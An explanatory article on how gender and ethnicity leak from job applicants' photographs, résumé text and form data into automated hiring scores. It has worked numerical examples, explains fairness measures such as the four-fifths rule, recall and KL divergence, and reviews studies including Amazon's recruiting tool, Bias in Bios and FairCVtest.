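# How gender and race leak from job applicants' photographs, text and form data into automated hiring scores

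## How a hiring model learns a trait it was never given

Many employers use software called a hiring model to score or rank job applicants. The model often receives no field for gender or race, but it can infer both from a photograph, a first name, the wording of a biography or a pattern of answers on a form. Gender and race are sensitive attributes, meaning traits on which hiring should not depend. Researchers use the term leakage when inputs that never name a sensitive attribute still contain information about it. Leakage alone does not change anyone's score, but it causes harm once the model has also acquired a bias against a group, because the model can then use the leaked information to apply that bias to individual applicants.

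Hiring has roughly four stages, according to *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019): sourcing applicants, screening them down to a manageable number, interviewing those who remain, and selecting who gets an offer. The boundaries between these stages are not always rigid. Employers now use software throughout this process. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, a survey of the field by Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2023), describes advertising and search tools at the sourcing stage, questionnaires, games and recorded video interviews at screening, and background checks and salary optimisation near the end. An average job posting draws more than 100 candidates, so a score can remove the most people at screening, before any recruiter has read their applications.

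A candidate profile is everything the model receives about one applicant. It usually contains form data (education, years of experience, languages, availability) and text such as a résumé or short biography, and sometimes a photograph or video. Each kind of input is called a modality.

### Embeddings and proxies

To calculate with a photograph or a paragraph, a neural network first turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar images or texts get similar lists. Developers of hiring models rarely train the embedding network from scratch. *Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning* (Peña, Serna and colleagues, 2023), for example, takes its face embeddings from a network trained only to recognise faces. Gender and ethnicity help to tell one face from another, so the embeddings contain information about both, even though the network was never trained to identify either.

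A proxy is a permitted input that is statistically related to a sensitive attribute. Fabris and colleagues give voice timbre and physical appearance in videos as proxies for gender, and names and spoken languages in a CV as proxies for a migration background. Because of proxies, deleting the gender column achieves little. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call that approach "fairness through unawareness" and reject it as ineffective because other features also encode the deleted attribute.

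### Two conditions for harm

A model trained to imitate past scores learns an attribute it was never given only when the inputs reveal that attribute and the labels (the scores it learns to reproduce) or the rest of the training data are biased. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (Peña, Fierrez and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which human annotators give women lower scores than men and the biographies reveal gender, so a model trained to minimise its error on those scores does better by inferring gender.

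A hiring model can learn bias from the labels it is trained on. These may be performance ratings, which supervisors' stereotypes can lower for women and Black employees, as Fabris and colleagues report. They may instead record how long past employees stayed. Groups that face more harassment at work tend to leave sooner, so the model then gives lower scores to later applicants from the same groups. Bias at an early stage of hiring also distorts the pool from which later stages draw their data.

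A model scores equally qualified groups differently only if its training labels are biased and its inputs carry information about group membership. Peña, Serna and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Bias in Multimodal AI* using FairCVtest, a set of synthetic job profiles with deliberately skewed scores. They found no gender gap when the labels were biased but the inputs held no trace of gender, and none when the model was given gender explicitly but trained on fair labels.

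A general-purpose large language model that rates a résumé on request may never have trained on hiring scores, so it has no biased labels in the strict sense, but it has absorbed associations from a vast body of text. Peña and colleagues review earlier findings that word embeddings reproduce well-documented human prejudices, and that embeddings trained on a hundred years of text track historical stereotypes about who does which job. Such associations can skew a model's ratings as biased labels would, and the employer who buys the model has no training scores to inspect.

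### A worked example

Suppose women and men apply in equal numbers and with equal merit, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Past assessors scored every man at his true merit and every woman 0.20 below hers. A hiring model trains on these scores. It receives each applicant's merit, through accurate form data, and one yes-or-no item irrelevant to the job, such as a hobby, that 80% of the women and 20% of the men list. It does not receive the applicant's gender.

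In a hypothetical group of 100 applicants who list the hobby and have a merit of 0.70, 80 are women with a label of 0.50 and 20 are men with a label of 0.70. The model cannot distinguish the women from the men, so it must give all 100 the same score. If training minimises squared error, the best single score is the mean label, 0.54, which is 0.16 below their merit. Among 100 applicants of the same merit who don't list the hobby, 20 are women and 80 are men, so the mean label is 0.66 and the deduction is only 0.04.

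Most women list the hobby and most men do not, so women lose more on average. Women lose 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.136 and men lose 0.2 × 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.064, a gap of 0.072. More generally, if the labels lower women's scores by b and the proxy matches gender with probability a, the gap is b(2a − 1)². The gap is zero if the labels are fair (b = 0) or the proxy is no better than a coin toss (a = 0.5). In the coin-toss case, every applicant loses 0.10, so the scores are wrong by the same amount for both groups.

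The result changes if the procedure penalises the absolute size of each error instead of its square. For the 100 applicants with the hobby, raising the score from 0.50 to 0.51 makes eighty errors larger by 0.01 and only twenty smaller by the same amount, so the score stays at 0.50. Minimising absolute error gives the median label, which here is the majority's label. Applicants with the hobby now lose the full 0.20, and those without it lose nothing. Women lose 0.16 on average and men 0.04, a gap of 0.12, or b(2a − 1).

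The gap is this large only when the labels have little random noise. If the labels of equally good applicants vary widely, the two clusters at 0.50 and 0.70 merge, the median moves towards the mean, and the gap shrinks towards 0.072. The FairCVtest experiments of 2020 and 2023 used mean absolute error as the penalty, while the 2025 experiments used root mean squared error, which favours predicting the mean.

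In both versions, the model penalises applicants for listing the hobby, not for being women. A fifth of the men list it and lose as much as the women who do, while a fifth of the women receive a small deduction or none.

Real profiles contain many proxies, and combining weak ones makes gender easier to predict. If a model has three proxies that each match gender 80% of the time and are independent of one another among women and among men, a majority vote of the three identifies gender in 89.6% of cases, and the squared-error gap grows from 0.072 to 0.132. An embedding can hold dozens of such proxies.

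The hobby is an easy proxy to deal with because it is irrelevant to the job. Years of experience may be related to both gender and competence, so deleting them would discard a legitimate qualification. One way to handle such cases is to use path-specific effects, which split a difference between groups into the parts that come through each input.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Employers act on scores by setting a cutoff. Suppose merit in the example is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the employer shortlists the top 20% of all applicants. With the absolute-error model, the cutoff is a score of 0.70. Someone without the hobby needs a merit of 0.70 to reach it, but someone with the hobby needs 0.90. The shortlist therefore includes 30% of those without the hobby and 10% of those with it, which comes to 14% of women and 26% of men.

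The selection-rate ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher, here 14/26, or 0.54. Some papers call it the p% score. The usual benchmark is 0.8. According to the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Raghavan and Kim (2024) give the example of an employer who selects 67% of Black and 90% of white applicants. The ratio is 67/90, or 0.74, which is below the benchmark. They stress that the rule is a rule of thumb for enforcement, not a legal definition of discrimination. Its official standing is also uncertain. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind the underlying guidelines has gone to the White House for review.

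A ratio does not reflect sample size. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, a ratio of 0.67, but one has 100 applicants of each gender and the other has 10. If the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have indicated adverse impact against men. Even the larger firm's figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a plain chi-squared test gives a probability of about 10% that a difference at least this large would arise by chance. Courts therefore tend to ask for tests of statistical significance.

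The ratio also changes with the cut-off, even for the same model. In the worked example, it is 0.79 if the employer shortlists the top half, 0.54 for the top fifth and 0.25 for the top tenth. The difference between the two selection rates is 12 percentage points in all three cases. Fabris and colleagues consider the difference easier to interpret but warn that it can miss large disparities when few people are selected. For the top tenth, for example, the 12-point gap is between 4% of women and 16% of men.

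Equal selection rates do not guarantee fair treatment. An employer could select the best male applicants and the same proportion of women at random, and the ratio of the two selection rates would still be 1.0. Hardt and colleagues raise this objection and add that requiring equal rates rules out even a perfectly accurate predictor when the true outcome differs between groups.

### Recall by group

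Their alternative, equal opportunity, applies only to qualified applicants. It requires the model to select the same share of them in every group, which means that every group has the same true positive rate, or recall.

In the example, the best fifth of applicants are those with a true merit of at least 0.80. The model shortlists all of them who do not list the hobby, but only half of those who do. Recall, the share of these top applicants who are shortlisted, is therefore 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60% for women and 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90% for men. The squared-error model produces smaller disparities on every measure.

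| Shortlist of the top 20% | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction with the hobby | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Deduction without it | 0.04 | 0 |
| Average gap between women and men | 0.072 | 0.12 |
| Women shortlisted | 16.4% | 14% |
| Men shortlisted | 23.6% | 26% |
| Selection-rate ratio | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Recall, women | 76% | 60% |
| Recall, men | 94% | 90% |

Measuring recall requires a reliable record of who was qualified, which biased labels do not provide. Suppose an auditor of the absolute-error model has only the old assessors' scores and counts the top fifth as qualified. Women then need a true merit of 0.90 to count as qualified, while men need only 0.70. Every woman who meets that standard is on the shortlist, so women's recall is 100%. Men's is 87%, because some qualified men with the hobby are left off. The auditor would conclude that the model favours women. Synthetic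 data avoid this error because their makers know the unbiased score of every profile. Employers do not have those scores, and they never learn how the applicants they rejected would have performed.

### KL divergence

Selection rates and recall depend on a cut-off, whereas Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution of scores in two groups. If p is the density of men's scores and q that of women's, the divergence is the average of ln(p/q) over the men's distribution. It is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Swapping p and q can change the value.

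For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means that differ by d, the divergence is d²/(2σ²). If the mean scores of women and men differ by 0.05, the divergence is 0.125 when σ is 0.1 and 3.125, or 25 times as large, when σ is 0.02.

This matters when comparing models, because some spread their scores widely and others cluster them closely. The sensitivity makes sense for a ranking, because a difference of 0.05 moves an applicant past many rivals when scores are close together. But for an employer who uses a fixed pass mark or reads the scores as amounts, a large divergence may reflect a trivial difference. Without the spread of the scores, readers can't tell from a published value whether the difference is trivial. The value also doesn't show which group fares worse. Fabris and colleagues class the measure as hard to interpret for reasons like these, but it is still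 useful for comparing versions of one model whose scores have a similar spread.

### Probe accuracy, and information that goes unused

The measures so far use a model's outputs. Researchers can also measure leakage inside the model by training a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict a sensitive attribute from an embedding. The measure is the probe's accuracy on new profiles, compared with random guessing, which is right 50% of the time with two groups of equal size and 33% with three.

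A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the score uses it. In the worked example, a probe given the hobby identifies gender with 80% accuracy. It would be just as accurate if the assessors had been perfectly fair, even though the hobby would then play no part in the score and the gap would be zero.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a network can encode information its task doesn't need. They trained language networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it could not help with the task. They then trained probes to read the tense of new sentences from the networks' embeddings. The probes were right 78% to 83% of the time, almost exactly as often as probes of networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from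 the ready-made word embeddings the networks started with. When the researchers used random starting embeddings instead, probe accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%. A hiring model built on a ready-made face or text embedding inherits information in the same way, whether or not its task needs it.

In FairCVtest, Peña and colleagues trained a hiring model on fair labels. A probe correctly identified gender from 65% of the model's embeddings, but the model's selection-rate ratio was 0.93 and the KL divergence between men's and women's scores was only 0.019.

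Recent work on the inner workings of AI models treats it as settled that probing shows what information is available in a model, not whether the model uses it (*What do your logits know?*, 2026). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that some of what a probe finds may be left over from earlier processing and never used in later steps. Researchers often prefer a simple linear probe because a more complex one may infer features that the network itself does not use, a risk that *Probing Classifiers* (2021) discusses.

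Information that reveals a sensitive attribute creates a risk of discrimination even when a model doesn't use it. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) calculated how accurately the sensitive attribute must be predictable from the remaining data before any decision based on those data could break the four-fifths rule. They measure this with the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates in the two groups, which is one half for guessing. The threshold is ½ − β/8, where β is the selection rate of the disadvantaged group. With 14% of women selected, it is 0.4825. The hobby predicts gender with a balanced error of 0.20, far below the threshold, so the data contain more than enough information for a model to discriminate. A particular model may not use that information to discriminate, but retraining the same system on worse labels could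 change that.

When few people are selected, hiring decisions can have a disparate impact even if they barely predict gender. If an employer selects 1% of women and 2% of men, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.5, but anyone guessing gender from those decisions would have a balanced error of 0.495, barely better than a coin toss. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) makes the general point that a high balanced error does not rule out disparate impact.

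Researchers have to change a cue to find out whether a score responds to it. In a counterfactual test, they give the model two profiles that differ only in one cue, such as the first name, and compare the scores. If the scores differ, the model uses the name, but even if they match, it may still use other proxies for gender or race that the test left unchanged.

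## Gender cues in the words of résumés and biographies

### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon built and then abandoned the best-known hiring model to penalise women for the wording of their résumés. Dastin (2018) reported its history for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, citing anonymous sources familiar with the project. Amazon began the work in 2014 and set up a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past résumés. The tool gave applicants one to five stars. Its training data were résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men.

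By 2015 the company had realised that the tool did not rate applicants for software and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants share, such as programming, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

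Amazon edited the models to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but this did not stop them from using others. The models also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017.

Accounts differ on whether the tool affected anyone. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied solely on them. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", though it did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations. The article gives no selection rates or score gaps, and Amazon released neither the models nor the data, so outsiders could not test the claims. Dastin also does not say what outcome the models learned to predict, so it is unclear whether the labels were biased. The labels would have been biased if the models learned to favour résumés like those of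 past employees, most of whom were men.

### Predicting occupations from biographies

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 short English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, and kept 28 common occupations, from professor (118,400 biographies) to rapper (1,406). They inferred each person's gender from the pronouns in the biography.

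The researchers then trained classifiers to predict a person's occupation from the biography after removing its first sentence, which names the job. This is a simpler task than scoring applicants, but if a classifier mislabels a female surgeon's biography, a recruiter who uses that classifier to find surgeons will not see her.

De-Arteaga and colleagues compared three ways of representing the text. The first, a "bag of words", records only which words occur. The second averages the embeddings of those words. The third, a recurrent neural network, reads the words in sequence and gives each an attention weight, which is larger for words that count more towards the prediction. The researchers trained each version once on the full text and once after scrubbing, which here meant deleting the person's first name and eleven words such as "she", "his" and "Mr".

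On the full text, recall was generally lower for whichever gender was the minority in an occupation. Scrubbing narrowed the gaps and left overall accuracy roughly unchanged, but some gaps remained very large. The correlation between an occupation's recall gap and its share of women fell only modestly.

| Representation | Correlation, full text | Correlation, scrubbed text | Predictions changed by swapping gender words | Accuracy in predicting gender from scrubbed text |
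|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 | 5.5% | 65.5% |
| Averaged word embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 | 12.2% | not reported |
| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 | 4.6% | 68.2% |

The fourth column comes from a counterfactual test in which the researchers removed first names from the test biographies and swapped gendered words, such as "she" and "he" or "Mr" and "Ms".

The people labelled as surgeons in this experiment had described themselves as surgeons, so the labels are not biased in the way that unfair assessors' scores are. The gaps can still arise because occupations differ in their share of women. Suppose a biography fits a surgeon and a physician equally well, the data contain equal numbers of both, and women are 15% of the surgeons and 50% of the physicians. If the text reveals that the person is a man, the probability that he is a surgeon is 0.85/(0.85 + 0.50), or 63%. For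 a woman it is 0.15/(0.15 + 0.50), or 23%. A classifier that maximises accuracy will therefore label him a surgeon and her a physician. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that their classifier may use gender in this way to separate similar occupations.

Separate classifiers were trained to predict gender from the scrubbed biographies, to measure how much gender information remained. The data covered 21 occupations with 1,000 biographies of each gender, so that occupation alone could not reveal gender. The classifiers reached accuracies of 65.5% and 68.2%, well above the 50% expected by chance.

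The words that most helped the recurrent network identify gender were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female", none of which was on the short list of deleted words. The occupation classifier also gave "women" more attention when it was trained without pronouns, which suggests that it was partly using the word in their place. A longer list would catch these five words, but De-Arteaga and colleagues considered it unfeasible to delete every word correlated with gender, because weaker correlations run through so much of the vocabulary.

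### How unequal recognition compounds an imbalance

When a classifier recognises women less often than men in an occupation where women are already a minority, they become an even smaller minority among the people it recognises. Let p be women's share of the occupation, and let TPRw and TPRm be the recall, or true positive rate, for women and men. Women's share of the correct identifications is then

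p·TPRw / (p·TPRw + (1 − p)·TPRm).

The denominator is the recall for everyone in the occupation, which is an average of the two groups' rates. When TPRw is lower than TPRm, the denominator is higher than TPRw, so the formula multiplies p by a number below one.

In the test data, 14.6% of the surgeons were women. The bag-of-words classifier, trained on the full text, correctly classified 54.5% of the female surgeons and 71% of the male surgeons. Women therefore made up about 11.6% of the surgeons it classified correctly.

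Repeated filtering makes the imbalance worse. Each pass multiplies the ratio of women to men by the ratio of their true positive rates (TPRw/TPRm), here 0.77. If the two rates stayed the same, women's share would fall to 9.2% after a second pass and 7.2% after a third. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten rounds with the recurrent network and let the recall gap widen as the underrepresented gender's share shrank, in line with the correlation across occupations. That gender's share fell further over time.

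The simulation assumes that the people correctly recognised in one round are the only candidates in the next. Real employers also find candidates through referrals and direct applications, so the decline would probably be slower. The formula also covers only correct identifications. A search for surgeons also returns some people who are not surgeons, and their gender mix could offset the imbalance or add to it.

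### Predicting gender from real résumés

Résumés are longer than web biographies, and applicants write them to get a particular job. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, analysed 709,000 résumés sent to eight US IT firms by applicants who had reported their gender. Men and women often have different careers, which would let a classifier identify gender from job histories alone. To limit this, Parasurama and Sedoc paired each man's résumé with a woman's that had the same degree level and broad field of study, similar skills and job titles, and a length of experience within two years of his. This left 348,000 résumés.

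Researchers trained classifiers to predict gender from résumés, then removed more and more of the text. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen man's résumé as more likely to be a man's than a randomly chosen woman's. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Text removed from the matched résumés | Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
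| Nothing | Word frequencies | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word frequencies | 0.78 |
| Also gendered words such as "waitress" | Word frequencies | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word frequencies | 0.75 |
| Same as the row above | BigBird | 0.82 |
| Also the 1,000 most predictive words | BigBird | 0.78 |
| Also the 10,000 most predictive words | BigBird | 0.72 |
| Also the 40,000 most predictive words | BigBird | 0.54 |

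BigBird, a language model that handles long documents and reads words in context, found more information about gender in the same scrubbed résumés than the simpler classifier did. Comparing only applicants for the same job lowers the figures by just 0.01 to 0.03, so the classifiers were detecting more than which jobs men and women apply for.

The last three rows probably understate the leakage. Parasurama and Sedoc deleted the predictive words from the test résumés but did not retrain BigBird on the shortened text. A retrained classifier could have found cues that the original did not use.

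Results from China are similar. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations*, used 6.9 million résumés from recruitment websites and gave their classifier only each applicant's summary of past work. It identified gender with 80% accuracy, which fell to 72% when they balanced the data so that women and men had the same mix of occupations, degrees and ages. These three factors therefore explain about a quarter of the classifier's advantage over guessing. Gender was harder to predict for applicants with higher degrees, perhaps because they learn a more standard way of writing.

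Accuracy figures can mislead when the groups differ in size. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) examined 8,992 letters for applicants to a US residency programme in anaesthesiology. They replaced male terms with female ones and trained three language models to recover each applicant's original gender. Accuracy reached 68%, but 69% of the letters were for men, so always answering "man" would have done as well. The 68% therefore does not itself demonstrate leakage, though Alexander and colleagues conclude that the models still beat chance, and they put more emphasis on a measure that gives women and men equal weight.

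### The cues that remain

Activities are among the clearest cues. The words most predictive of men in the BigBird model included "eagle" and "scout", presumably from Eagle Scout, a rank long open only to boys. Those for women included "hopper" and "grace", probably from the Grace Hopper Celebration, a conference for women in computing. "Ballet" was also on the women's list, even though Parasurama and Sedoc had already used a Wikipedia list to delete hobbies. "His" and "mom" remained because they were missing from the list of gendered words to delete.

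*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a language model could guess gender and ethnicity from combinations of such details. The researchers wrote 100 synthetic résumés without names for real job advertisements in Singapore, then added languages, extracurricular activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women of four ethnicities. Google's Gemini 3 Flash guessed gender with an F1 score of 0.47 from languages alone, where 1 is perfect classification. The score rose to 0.77 when activities were added, 0.86 with volunteering as well, and 0.98 with all four types of detail. Guesses about ethnicity depended almost entirely on languages, and without them the score was only 0.13. The high scores partly reflect the researchers' deliberate choice of stereotypical details, such as building computers for men and baking for women, whereas real applicants'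 interests overlap far more.

Education can reveal gender through the institution or the subject. "Wellesley", the name of a women's college, was one of BigBird's strongest cues to gender, and Amazon's tool reportedly penalised graduates of two women's colleges. Field of study can reveal gender when men and women choose different subjects, but broad differences in education and career accounted for little of the leakage in the US résumés. Matching applicants on degree, field, experience and skills lowered the AUROC for predicting gender only from 0.88 to 0.85.

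In Emory Goizueta Business School's interview *Should We Permit AI to Determine Gender and Race from Resumes?* (2024), Parasurama said that "married" and references to parenthood indicated men, since employers tend to regard fathers as more responsible and mothers as less reliable. A career gap can reveal gender even when a résumé doesn't mention family, because women more often leave paid work to care for children, but none of these experiments isolates the effect of gaps.

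Word choice is the hardest cue to remove. Psychologists distinguish agentic words, such as "assertive" and "confident", which people associate with men, from communal words, such as "helpful" and "interpersonal", which they associate with women. WIA Report's *"Communal" Language on Women's Resumes May Be Preventing Their Success* (2024) describes an analysis of more than 2,500 résumés on the job site Indeed. Women used more communal words than men, whatever job they sought, but the two groups did not differ in their use of agentic words. Parasurama and Sedoc (2022) stress in *Gendered Language in Resumes and its Implications for Algorithmic Bias in Hiring* that many words that predict gender have no obvious connection with either stereotype. Style also differed in the Chinese data, where women wrote shorter résumés with longer sentences and a wider vocabulary.

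Language models can also add gender cues when they write résumés. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, paired each of 30 real profiles from a German job-matching company with 40 names. None of the profiles stated a gender. Several language models each wrote 1,200 German résumés from these pairs. The researchers removed the names, converted gendered job titles to common forms and trained a simple classifier on the remaining words. It identified the gender of the removed name with 82.5% accuracy for résumés by GPT-4o-mini, 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 67% for Qwen 3 8B. Since the same 30 profiles appeared under men's and women's names, the language models must have introduced the gender cues.

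Much of that difference came from ways of saying "specialist". The models used the neutral German word *Fachkraft* more often under women's names, and GPT-4o-mini used the gendered pair *Fachmann/Fachfrau* more often under men's names. The researchers had merged *Fachmann* and *Fachfrau* into a single term but left *Fachkraft* separate, so the choice between the two still revealed gender. Merging all three would have removed this cue, but not others, such as Gemini's preference for *Profi* under men's names. Ethnicity leaked much less, and the classifier distinguished German from Turkish names at or close to chance for these three models.

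### Effects on callbacks and scores

A classifier's success at predicting gender does not show that any employer or hiring model treated women differently. Parasurama and Sedoc had data on which applicants received callbacks and trained a second model to predict this outcome. They reported how well the model predicted callbacks, but not whether women with more feminine résumés received fewer callbacks.

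Experiments with human readers provide some evidence that gendered wording affects hiring decisions. In the second part of the research that WIA Report describes, more than 300 people read fictional résumés that used communal and agentic words as often as the real ones did. Women who used communal language were less likely to win approval for an IT job, while the same language made no difference for men. Yet a less feminine style may not help women. Qu and colleagues cite earlier research in which women who used less feminine language in cover letters were less likely to be hired for male-dominated jobs. In both cases, readers may have reacted to the combination of gender and style, so the results do not apply directly to a model that is given only the words.

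Tan and colleagues tested 18 language models on their 4,100 Singapore résumés. In one test, each model scored every résumé from 1 to 100 for its job, and the researchers counted how often each of the eight groups scored highest. Résumés with men's activities and hobbies ranked above those with women's in all four ethnic groups, by 0.79 to 1.15 places out of eight. In another test, the models chose between a résumé with these details and an otherwise identical one without them. The men's versions ranked higher among Chinese and Caucasian applicants but lower among Malay and Indian ones. Ethnicity had a larger and more consistent effect than gender. Across the two tests, the gap between the most and least successful groups averaged about 6 to 7 percentage points. The researchers regard this as a measure of how vulnerable the models are, not an estimate of discrimination in real hiring.

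Wording can affect scores even without biased past decisions. Some systems rank résumés by their similarity to the job advertisement. Parasurama and Sedoc point out that men's résumés may match the advertisement better if it uses language more common among men. The advertisement's wording can also matter when a model has information about the applicant's gender. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) found that the models they tested recommended women less strongly for jobs advertised in agentic language.

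### Gender cues that are also qualifications

A preference for these words may not be bias, because some of them describe real qualifications. Tan and colleagues concede that membership of a robotics club could indicate technical interest and problem-solving ability. They doubt that this explains all their results, because the eight groups ranked in a similar order across male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. In another of their tests, the résumés differed only in the languages listed, and the version associated with Chinese applicants won most often in all four models. That test concerns ethnicity, so it does not settle whether the models preferred men's activities for legitimate reasons. The language preference could also be legitimate, since an employer in Singapore may value Mandarin without requiring it.

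Gender cues in recommendation letters are also hard to remove without hiding relevant achievements. Alexander and colleagues deleted single words to see which deletions changed the predicted gender, and the most influential words included "research", "leadership" and "anesthesia". De-Arteaga and colleagues similarly note that men's and women's biographies may differ because men and women specialise in different areas of the same occupation.

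Much of the gender information in résumés seems unnecessary for screening. Parasurama and Sedoc could remove words that predict gender until the AUROC for gender fell to about 0.7 without making their callback model less accurate. Removing more words reduced its accuracy, and by the time gender was almost undetectable the model was useless. The model was predicting recruiters' past decisions, so if the recruiters had favoured men, hiding gender would make its predictions less accurate even if it made them fairer. The drop in accuracy therefore does not necessarily mean that information about merit was lost.

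A better check would be whether a word predicts job performance among women alone and among men alone. The hobby in the worked example would fail, because women who list it are no better at the job than women who don't. Membership of a robotics club might pass. But this check, like recall, requires a reliable record of who was good at the job.

Even a word that passes can receive too much weight. Suppose that robotics club members are better at the job by 0.05 on the merit scale, beyond what the rest of the form shows, and that 80% of men and 20% of women belong to one. If the old assessors marked every woman down by 0.20, a model that minimises squared error will deduct 0.04 from members, who are mostly men, and 0.16 from everyone else. Membership then raises an applicant's score by 0.17, with 0.05 reflecting skill and 0.12 coming from the bias against women, and deleting the item would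 remove both parts.

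## What a face photograph adds to a hiring score

A word in a résumé can both reveal an applicant's gender and describe a real skill, so its effect on a score is hard to judge. The effect of a photograph is easier to test, because researchers can attach a face to a profile without changing the applicant's merit. In the first version of FairCVtest, in 2020, Peña and colleagues deliberately biased the labels, trained a hiring model with and without photographs, and measured how much of the bias reached the scores.

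### The synthetic profiles

Peña and colleagues' dataset, FairCVdb, contains 24,000 synthetic candidate profiles. Twelve numbers in each profile describe the applicant's competencies: education, availability, previous experience, whether there is a letter of recommendation, and proficiency in each of eight languages. They generated the education levels from US Census Bureau figures, without distinguishing by gender or ethnic group.

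Each profile also has a gender, an ethnic group and a photograph of a real person who matches both. The photographs come from DiveFace, a collection that Morales, Fierrez and colleagues (2019) presented in *SensitiveNets*. It contains Flickr pictures of 24,000 people, 4,000 in each of the six combinations of gender and ethnic group.

The three ethnic groups are broad. One covers people with origins in Japan, China, Korea and nearby countries, another covers Europe, North America and Latin America, and the third combines Sub-Saharan Africa with India, Bangladesh and Bhutan. Morales and colleagues labelled the faces with a classifier and then checked the results by hand, so the labels record how people look, which may differ from how they identify. They acknowledge that the world has more than 5,000 ethnic groups and say they chose three to make the differences as large as possible. Such broad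 groups make ethnicity easier to read from a face than finer ones would. Gender has two values, and Peña and colleagues later explained that they use the word for the outward perception of biological sex.

The merit score T of a profile is a weighted sum of its competencies plus a little noise:

T = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + α₁₂x₁₂ + β

Here x₁ to x₁₂ are the competencies. Peña and colleagues set the weights, α₁ to α₁₂, by hand after consulting a recruitment expert. The last term, β, is a small random amount from a normal distribution, so two applicants with identical competencies can receive slightly different scores. The formula does not include gender or ethnicity, and its results serve as the fair labels.

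The researchers created gender-biased labels by penalising women's scores. They created a separate set of ethnicity-biased labels by penalising one ethnic group and, as Peña and colleagues specified in 2023, raising the scores of another by the inverse of the penalty. The 2020 paper does not state the size of the penalty.

### The hiring model and the face embedding

The hiring model is a small neural network with two hidden layers of ten units each, and it outputs a score between 0 and 1. The researchers trained it on 19,200 profiles to minimise the mean absolute error and tested it on the other 4,800. Both sets contained equal numbers of men and women, and equal numbers of people from each ethnic group.

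ResNet-50, a common image network trained only for face recognition (telling whether two photographs show the same person), turned each photograph into numbers. Its last convolutional layer produces 2,048 numbers per photograph. An added layer compresses these to 20, closer to the number of competencies, and face recognition using the 20 numbers was still competitive.

### Results for gender

Peña and colleagues trained four versions of the model. All four received the 12 competencies but differed in their labels and other inputs. The researchers then shortlisted the 100 highest-scoring applicants from the 4,800 test profiles.

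| Labels | Additional input | Men in the top 100 | Women in the top 100 | Selection-rate ratio | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Gender | 51 | 49 | 0.96 | close to 0 |
| Gender-biased | Gender | 87 | 13 | 0.15 | 0.452 |
| Gender-biased | None | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | close to 0 |
| Gender-biased | Face embedding | 77 | 23 | 0.30 | 0.171 |

With the face embedding, the model selected 77 of the 2,400 men in the test set (3.2%) and 23 of the 2,400 women (1.0%). The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 23/77, or 0.30, far below the four-fifths benchmark.

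The bottom two rows use the same labels and competencies, so comparing them isolates the effect of the photograph. Adding the face raised the number of men in the top 100 from 50 to 77. Chance cannot plausibly explain this, because if gender made no difference, about 19 in 20 such shortlists would contain between 40 and 60 men. The gap also disappeared when the researchers removed gender information from the face embedding, which supports the conclusion that the model was using that information.

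The ratio is so low partly because the shortlist takes only the top 2% of applicants. If the scores of each gender are roughly normal with the same spread, the formula for KL divergence implies that men's and women's average scores differ by 0.95 standard deviations when the model receives gender and by 0.58 when it receives the face. These gaps would put about 92 men in the top 100 with gender and 81 with the face, slightly more than the actual 87 and 77, so the KL divergence and the makeup of the shortlist agree reasonably well.

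By this estimate, the gap with the photograph was about 60% as large as the gap when the model received gender directly. In the worked example with absolute error, a yes-or-no item would have the same effect if it matched gender about 80% of the time. The comparison is rough because a face embedding is a set of graded numbers rather than a single yes-or-no value.

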